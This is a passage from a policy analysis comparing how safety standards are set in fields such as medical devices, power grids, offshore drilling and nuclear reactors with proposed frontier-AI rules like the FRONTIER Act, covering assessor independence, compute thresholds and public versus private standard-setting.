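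The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete, so an IVO that falls behind risks losing its business. None of the older fields in this comparison has a rule quite like this, and an outdated standard can stay in their regulations for decades. The rule will only work if the Under Secretary's own staff know enough to recognise an obsolete test.

There should be enough assessors, unlike in the Pentagon's scheme, because only a handful of developers are large enough to need one. Ten such companies would need about 20 regular reports a year in total. But each report would require rare expertise, and many people who have it work for the companies being assessed.

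A bad report would not by itself stop a model. The developer must say what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, but leaving the risk too high is not directly a violation under the bill. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, the main sanction is an emergency order. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones up to ten years in prison.

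The FRONTIER Act gives the government a power over AI somewhat like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down a reactor. But the commission also requires a licence before a reactor starts up, while the Act lets a developer release a model without outside approval.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

IVOs would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This tests the outcome, so a company can't pass just by having an orderly process, but nobody knows how to carry out the test.

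Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year, and the disaster people fear would kill a million people. If a life is valued at $10 million, the harm comes to $10 trillion. The benefits B outweigh the expected harm as long as the yearly probability p satisfies

p < B / H = $100 billion / $10 trillion = 0.01

So the model would pass with a yearly chance of disaster just under 1%. That seems far too high, and a more profitable model could pass with an even higher risk. The people killed might also have received little of the benefit.

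In practice, p is very uncertain. One IVO might put it at 1 in 1,000 and pass the model, while another might put it at 1 in 20 and fail it, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. The benefits are also hard to estimate, and the developer will usually know more about them than the assessor does.

The test also allows developers to skip cheap precautions. If the yearly chance of disaster in the example were 0.5%, the expected harm would be $50 billion. A $1 million safeguard that halved the chance would prevent an average of $25 billion in harm a year. The model would pass without it, because $50 billion is less than $100 billion. The British offshore rule would require the developer to add the safeguard, because its cost is tiny compared with the benefit.

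A fixed limit on the probability of a disaster would avoid some of these problems, though that probability would still be hard to estimate. The Under Secretary's rules could help by specifying how IVOs should treat uncertainty, for example by using a cautious estimate of the risk. Without such rules, developers would have good reason to look for the most optimistic IVO.

### A compute line that can only rise

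The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, issued when training compute was a reasonable rough guide to a model's abilities. Developers have since learned to build much more capable models with the same compute.

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reveals how poorly the line now fits. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need

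10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

next year, and would fall below even the EU's line of 10^25 in about 15 months.

The bill would cover Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above the compute threshold, because it would then count as a frontier developer. But the framework, public reports and incident reports would only have to cover frontier models. The emergency power would also apply only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it to suspend a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

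The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill doesn't allow the Under Secretary to do that. Lawmakers probably wanted to assure smaller companies that the rules wouldn't extend to them, which is a fair concern because the basic reporting duties have no minimum revenue. But the bill already uses revenue and spending to exempt smaller firms from the expensive duties. Letting the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction would require very little redrafting.

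California, New York and Illinois use the same 10^26 figure, so all three have the same problem. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, had warned about it in *Legal considerations for defining "frontier model"* (2024), which discussed the legal obstacles to updating such definitions quickly. Rules can become outdated because legislatures write technical numbers into statutes, as well as because consensus committees are slow.

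### When the developer pays its assessor

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. An IVO that fails a model risks losing the client, and it may have few others because the market is so small. If five IVOs shared ten developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income.

Financial auditing has had this problem for a long time. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and created a board to inspect them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

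The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs disclose their funding. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, and GAO would report every year on whether the IVOs are independent. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bans payments that depend on the result and any financial interest between the auditor and the company it audits. It leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report.

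An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This threat is weaker when disasters are rare. If a lenient IVO approves a model with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, it has a 95% chance (0.99^5) of collecting five years of fees before any disaster exposes its mistake. Injured people could rarely sue it either, because the bill makes IVOs immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work without this immunity if one error could bankrupt them, but it removes a pressure that made boiler insurers careful inspectors.

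The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 473 plants. In the treatment group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

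Congress could copy the first two parts easily. The Under Secretary already collects fees from large developers to cover registration costs, and could collect another fee to pay IVOs and then assign an IVO to each developer. Repeating the measurements is harder. A second inspector can sample the same chimney, but no one can directly measure the chance that a model will help cause a disaster, so a second IVO can only offer another judgment of that chance. It could still repeat the measurable parts, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards.

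### Rival proposals

The competing proposals differ mainly in who would set the level of safety. OpenAI asked California's governor in an August 2025 letter to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. OpenAI had already done both. The request was a reasonable way to avoid duplicate paperwork, and the Code contains real duties. But CAISI's agreements have no public pass mark, so a developer could have satisfied the state just by letting the government run some tests.

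Senator Maria Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill from 2024, would have given CAISI's predecessor a firm legal basis and directed it to develop voluntary standards with industry. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but it never became law. It would have put more expertise inside the government without giving anyone the power to enforce the standards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to have that power. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that let states set stricter rules. The groups did not explain in the letter how a new agency would find the expertise to write good standards. Private bodies could still supply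 the technical details under a binding federal target.

Such a target would probably be easiest to write for security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, defines five levels of protection for the files that contain a trained model, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable governments. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to describe how they protect these files, but a regulator could name the level a given model needs. It would then have to find enough people to check that developers meet that level, as the Pentagon's experience shows.

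At the other end of the debate, the Cato Institute's Londono prefers self-regulation. Voluntary commitments are quicker to change than a statute, as the 10^26-operation threshold illustrates, and they avoid fixed costs that small firms struggle to pay. But companies can also weaken them quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened earlier commitments.

The sharpest disagreement has been over state laws. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Unlike the ban in the June draft, this one has no end date. It would also take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so the country could have weaker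 rules for some months than before. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, adds that the July text leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections while creating a channel for employees to report incidents.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. It has two main rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to its sponsors' outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

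None of these bills is close to becoming law. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so supporters will probably have a better chance with a reintroduced bill. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

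## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six older fields and the three AI efforts compare as follows:

| Case | Who decides the text | How long a change takes | Who checks | Before or after the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Committees with many manufacturers; FDA staff take part | About a year from publication to FDA's notice, often with a three-year transition | FDA, before sale | Hip tests changed eight to 11 years after the first warning |
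| Cybersecurity | NIST, an international committee or the card networks | Four to nine years between the latest main editions | Mostly the firm itself | Binding pipeline rules came 20 days after the Colonial attack |
| Buildings | Committees; government officials cast the final vote on most ICC codes | Three to six years, then local adoption | Local building departments | Earthquake target before the disaster, tornado loads ten years after |
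| Power grid | Members, mostly from industry; NERC's board can override them | From 90 days to more than 13 years | NERC and its regional bodies, with fines | Freeze rules after the 2021 storm |
| Offshore drilling | API | 17 years from voluntary to mandatory safety programmes | Auditors whom the operator hires | After Deepwater Horizon |
| Boilers and reactors | ASME committees; the NRC adds conditions and sets safety goals | About three years to adopt an edition | Insurers and states for boilers, the NRC for reactors | New inspection order 11 months after the Davis-Besse discovery |
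| US frontier AI standard | INCITS | No completion date | Not yet known | No disaster so far, and no public draft |
| EU AI Act | European standards bodies; appointed experts for the Code of Practice | 38 months for the first main standard, nine for the Code | Mostly the firm for high-risk systems, the AI Office for the largest models | Code written before any disaster |
| US AI laws and bills | Developers now; a federal official under the FRONTIER Act | 180 days for the first federal rules, if the Act passes | No one in most states; licensed assessors under the Act | Before any disaster |

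### What varies with what

Affected firms seldom hold a clear majority of the votes, but they often hold enough to block a proposal. Home builders had four of 11 regular votes on the residential code committee, and power companies can defeat a grid standard because it needs two-thirds support. These votes matter less when a public body has already set the task, as the NRC did before the nuclear lobby wrote its post-Fukushima emergency plan.

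Speed depends less on whether a public or private body writes the standard than on whether someone can force a decision. TSA had emergency powers, NERC wrote its first physical security standard under a 90-day deadline from FERC, and the experts who drafted Europe's Code could settle disputes themselves. TSA and the Code's experts also had existing documents to start from, so they were fast partly because of earlier, slower work.

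How closely inspectors check firms depends partly on how many firms there are. The NRC can keep inspectors at every plant because there are few reactors, whereas the Pentagon had far too few assessors for its thousands of contractors. Frontier AI, with a handful of large developers, is much closer to the nuclear case. But inspectors also need the power to withhold approval, and the FDA, the NRC and town building departments can all do so before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

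Most of the standards changed after a disaster. The main exceptions are the earthquake target, the solar storm benchmark and the NRC's plant-wide safety goals. In each of these, scientists or engineers could estimate the hazard from evidence such as fault movements, magnetic measurements or pump failure rates, rather than by counting disasters.

### Are private standards the best of the imperfect options?

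Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the fullest recent case for governing AI through private standards. They concede that such standards are voluntary and that industry can capture them. But they argue that no regulator is expert, fast, democratic and cheap all at once, so people should compare private standards with government regulation as it works in practice. They judge private standards the most promising "second-best", with the government enforcing companies' promises, policing anticompetitive conduct and threatening to step in if the standards are too weak.

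This is the right test, and regulators do poorly on it in several of these fields. In 2004, OSHA's rules still cited some private standards that were more than 60 years old. But the article mostly compares private standards with traditional regulation, and includes little about arrangements in which an agency sets the target or reviews the result and a private body supplies the detail. Medical devices, reactors and much of building safety are regulated roughly this way.

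The argument about expertise is strong. Mueller and Yoo note that companies can pay a new AI PhD up to $800,000, and company staff see failures first. Even the commission that criticised API acknowledged its technical knowledge. But an agency can gain much of this knowledge by sending its own staff to standards committees, as FDA and the NRC do. Expertise also does not settle how much risk other people should bear. The offshore industry knew how to run a pressure test on a well but had no written standard for interpreting the results.

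On agility, they argue that regulators learn of advances late and then need years to respond. Their best example is the use of training compute to decide which models a law covers. A few months after California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with much less compute. Later events support their argument, because several state laws now use the same threshold and it already misses some leading models. But committees can be slow too. The power industry's standards body took more than a decade to produce a rule on frozen equipment, and Europe's standards bodies spent four times as long on their first main AI standard as appointed experts spent on the Code.

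Mueller and Yoo also warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s, ISO planned a full set of computer network protocols in advance, with the backing of many governments. These protocols lost to simpler ones from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members wanted to see working code before they approved anything. Testing first works well for network protocols because a failed trial does little harm. It is much less useful for a safeguard against a biological attack, because nobody can test the safeguard under real conditions.

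They think people exaggerate the danger of capture, because chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things. They also point out that agencies face lopsided lobbying, citing a study which found that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. Rivalry between companies helps when one of them gains from a safer standard. It helped less for the power grid, where most of the industry opposed a freeze standard in 2013.

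One remedy they suggest is that a standards body might require consensus within each stakeholder group, so that a large industry majority could not outvote civil society. This could backfire, because producers would get the same protection, and any one industry group could then block a stricter rule by itself.

The claim about scale is that private standards cross borders more easily than laws do. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014), for example, credits private initiatives with a 97% fall in dolphin deaths worldwide. Device makers use the same ISO and IEC standards in many countries. But governments don't always accept international standards, as when the European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's quality rules. Mistakes can also cross borders, as when the random-number generator with the suspected back door was included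 in both an American standard and an international one.

Most of Mueller and Yoo's examples come from digital technology, such as Wi-Fi, the web and internet domain names. A laptop that doesn't follow the Wi-Fi standard can't connect, so the market enforces the standard. An AI developer that skips an expensive safeguard may lose nothing for years. Mueller and Yoo recognise this difference and rely on lawsuits, public anger and the threat of regulation to put pressure on developers. But the threat of a lawsuit is weakest when the damage would exceed what the firm can pay.

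They do not treat catastrophic risk as a separate problem. They come closest when they discuss the vetoed California bill, mainly to show how thresholds go out of date, and when they consider whether waiting for proven methods would expose the public to avoidable harm. They reply that a premature standard can create an illusion of safety. The warning is fair, but it leaves open what developers should do until the methods are proven.

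### Direct comparisons of public and private standards

In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared four pairs of standards, each with a public and a private standard in the same area. He called a standard reasonable if credible evidence suggested that its benefits were more than trivial and roughly in line with its costs.

| Hazard | Private standard | Public standard |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions in grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
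| Woodstoves | UL: reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: too strict |
| Gas space heaters | American Gas Association's laboratories: reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: reasonable |
| Fires aboard aircraft | NFPA: too strict | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict |

Cheit concluded that neither the public nor the private sector was clearly better. Private bodies acted earlier, revised their standards more often and knew more about the products. NFPA had a grain elevator standard more than 50 years before OSHA considered one, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission took years to separate the different types of space heater in its injury statistics. UL also inspected the factories it certified at least four times a year, more often than any public scheme Cheit knew of.

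Agencies were better at tracking injuries. The consumer commission collected reports from emergency rooms, whereas UL and NFPA relied partly on newspaper clippings. Private bodies had little reason to pay for data that their rivals could also use, and companies feared that injury records would end up in court. Only agencies seriously considered banning a product. UL's business is certifying products, so it gains little by deciding that one should not be sold. This is a reason to doubt that an industry committee would be the best judge of when an AI developer should hold back a model.

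The grain elevator case comes closest to a severe hazard. Grain dust can explode more violently than the same quantity of TNT, and such explosions killed 65 people in 1977. NFPA's committee hardly changed its standard afterwards. The standard's main cleaning rule required only that "dust shall be removed concurrently with operations". A numerical limit was already available. Continental Grain, whose representative chaired the committee, used a limit of one-eighth of an inch of dust in its own facilities.

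Cheit thinks the committee was vague largely because it feared lawsuits. A precise limit would have given injured workers evidence against any owner who exceeded it. So liability, which Mueller and Yoo expect to make companies careful, can also weaken a standard.

The threat of regulation had uneven effects. Cheit found that it was a dominant motive in only one of the four cases, space heaters. For years the private committee had refused to require a sensor that shuts off a heater when oxygen runs low, calling the technology unproven. It added the requirement after the consumer commission did, and the commission later withdrew its own rule. The grain committee knew that OSHA was preparing a rule and still refused to adopt serious dust controls. API responded to the prospect of offshore regulation by asking for time to write its own standard, and it was given 17 years to do so.

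Cheit deliberately studied private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations, which he considered least likely to serve the public. His results therefore provide little evidence about API, or about a standard written by an association of AI developers.

Later work has more data but is narrower in scope. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, still described evidence on whether self-regulation works as "scarce". Much of it concerns Responsible Care, a safety and pollution programme that the American chemical industry's trade association began after a 1984 gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

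Safer companies may be more likely to join such a programme, so simply comparing members with non-members is misleading. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) tried to correct for this with data on 2,963 plants. It looked at companies that joined because of regulatory pressure over pollution, which should not by itself affect accidents, and found that membership reduced accidents. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving more slowly on pollution than other companies.

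From 2005, members also had to get outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared how accidents changed at members' and non-members' plants, using 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect. They could have missed a modest benefit, since accidents are uncommon at any one plant. But the result gives little support to the idea that adding an auditor is enough, and it is consistent with the offshore audits that kept finding the same weaknesses.

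### Why standards are weak on rare disasters

One explanation is that committees get too little feedback when disasters are rare. Boiler rules improved when boilers were exploding hundreds of times a year. But no solar storm like the one in 1859 has hit a modern grid, and experts still disagree about how strong a storm to plan for.

This explanation doesn't work for frozen power plants. Cold weather had repeatedly knocked out generators before the 2021 storm, and investigators understood why, but there was still no binding rule. Grain elevators exploded about 23 times a year between 1976 and 1987, and the committee should have learned from that that dust mattered. The earthquake target is a counterexample in the other direction, since engineers agreed on an explicit limit for a rare hazard because they could estimate the hazard without waiting for buildings to collapse.

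Another explanation is that the people who pay for a precaution often aren't the ones harmed when it is left out. A generator's owner pays for insulation every year, while most of the harm from a blackout falls on customers. Boiler insurers did have to pay for explosions, and they sent inspectors.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company also harmed others, and that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed a self-regulatory body. Such shared harm gives companies a reason to police each other, as reactor owners do. But a programme that reassures investors more than it improves safety could weaken that reason.

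Davis-Besse shows that a company can neglect a risk even when it would bear heavy losses itself. FirstEnergy stood to lose a very valuable reactor, yet it put off the work that would have made the corrosion easier to find. Both the company and the regulator had misjudged the danger.

Consensus rules can also let the affected firms veto a costly requirement. The best evidence is from the grid, where NERC's board approved tighter cold-weather rules in April 2025 after its members had failed to agree. The board and the members were considering the same hazard, evidence and cost. FERC's deadline pushed the board to act, but it had not been enough to get the members to agree.

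A veto matters only if firms want to use it, which depends partly on who pays. Removing the veto also doesn't guarantee a strict rule. Government officials cast the final votes on ICC's building code, yet detailed rules against progressive collapse repeatedly met resistance. The lack of an estimate of how often buildings would be attacked seems to have mattered more there than a veto. Cheit found that UL's engineers wrote standards in-house and did not need every manufacturer's consent, which helps explain why UL's standards were sometimes strict. UL still avoided addressing some hazards that it blamed on careless users.

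Offshore drilling can't help distinguish between these explanations, because all three applied: major spills were rare, outsiders bore much of the risk, and the industry's own association controlled the text. None of the three explains the flawed random-number generator well. Researchers had published the weakness, and no affected industry was resisting an expensive fix. NIST had deferred to an intelligence agency that may have wanted the weakness there. The explanations can't yet be tested on AI, because nobody has finished a consensus standard specifically for catastrophic risk from frontier models.

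### The limits of arguing from these cases

Several of these fields are well known because something went badly wrong. If eight in ten fields with a disaster had slow committees, that would be little evidence that slowness contributes to disasters unless slow committees were less common in fields without one. We have no comparable set of fields without disasters here, so we can't make that comparison.

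Disasters that a standard prevented are also mostly invisible. Nobody knows, for example, who was saved by a thicker boiler plate. When a disaster does happen, investigators look for the missing rule and usually find one, which makes the warning signs seem clearer than they were. Nuclear precursors and the attack on HAWK are partial exceptions, because people could see the danger before it did any harm.

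AI also changes faster than the older fields, which makes comparison harder. Steel and concrete behave much the same when a committee finishes a standard as when it started, but AI models may be far more capable by then. A delay that is tolerable for the boiler code might make an AI test useless.

Because there are few frontier developers, regulators could inspect each one closely, and the firms could reach agreement quickly. But independent experts are scarce, and assessors would depend on a few clients. Statistical comparisons like those for chemical plants will also be nearly impossible with so few firms.

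The biggest difference is probably that the tests for AI are less mature. By 2011 engineers already knew how to stop a power plant's sensors from freezing, and the long argument that followed was mostly over whether to require it and who would pay. For frontier AI, nobody can yet measure well how much a model raises the chance of a disaster, or how much a safeguard lowers it. Removing the industry's veto would therefore probably achieve less for AI at first than it did for the grid.
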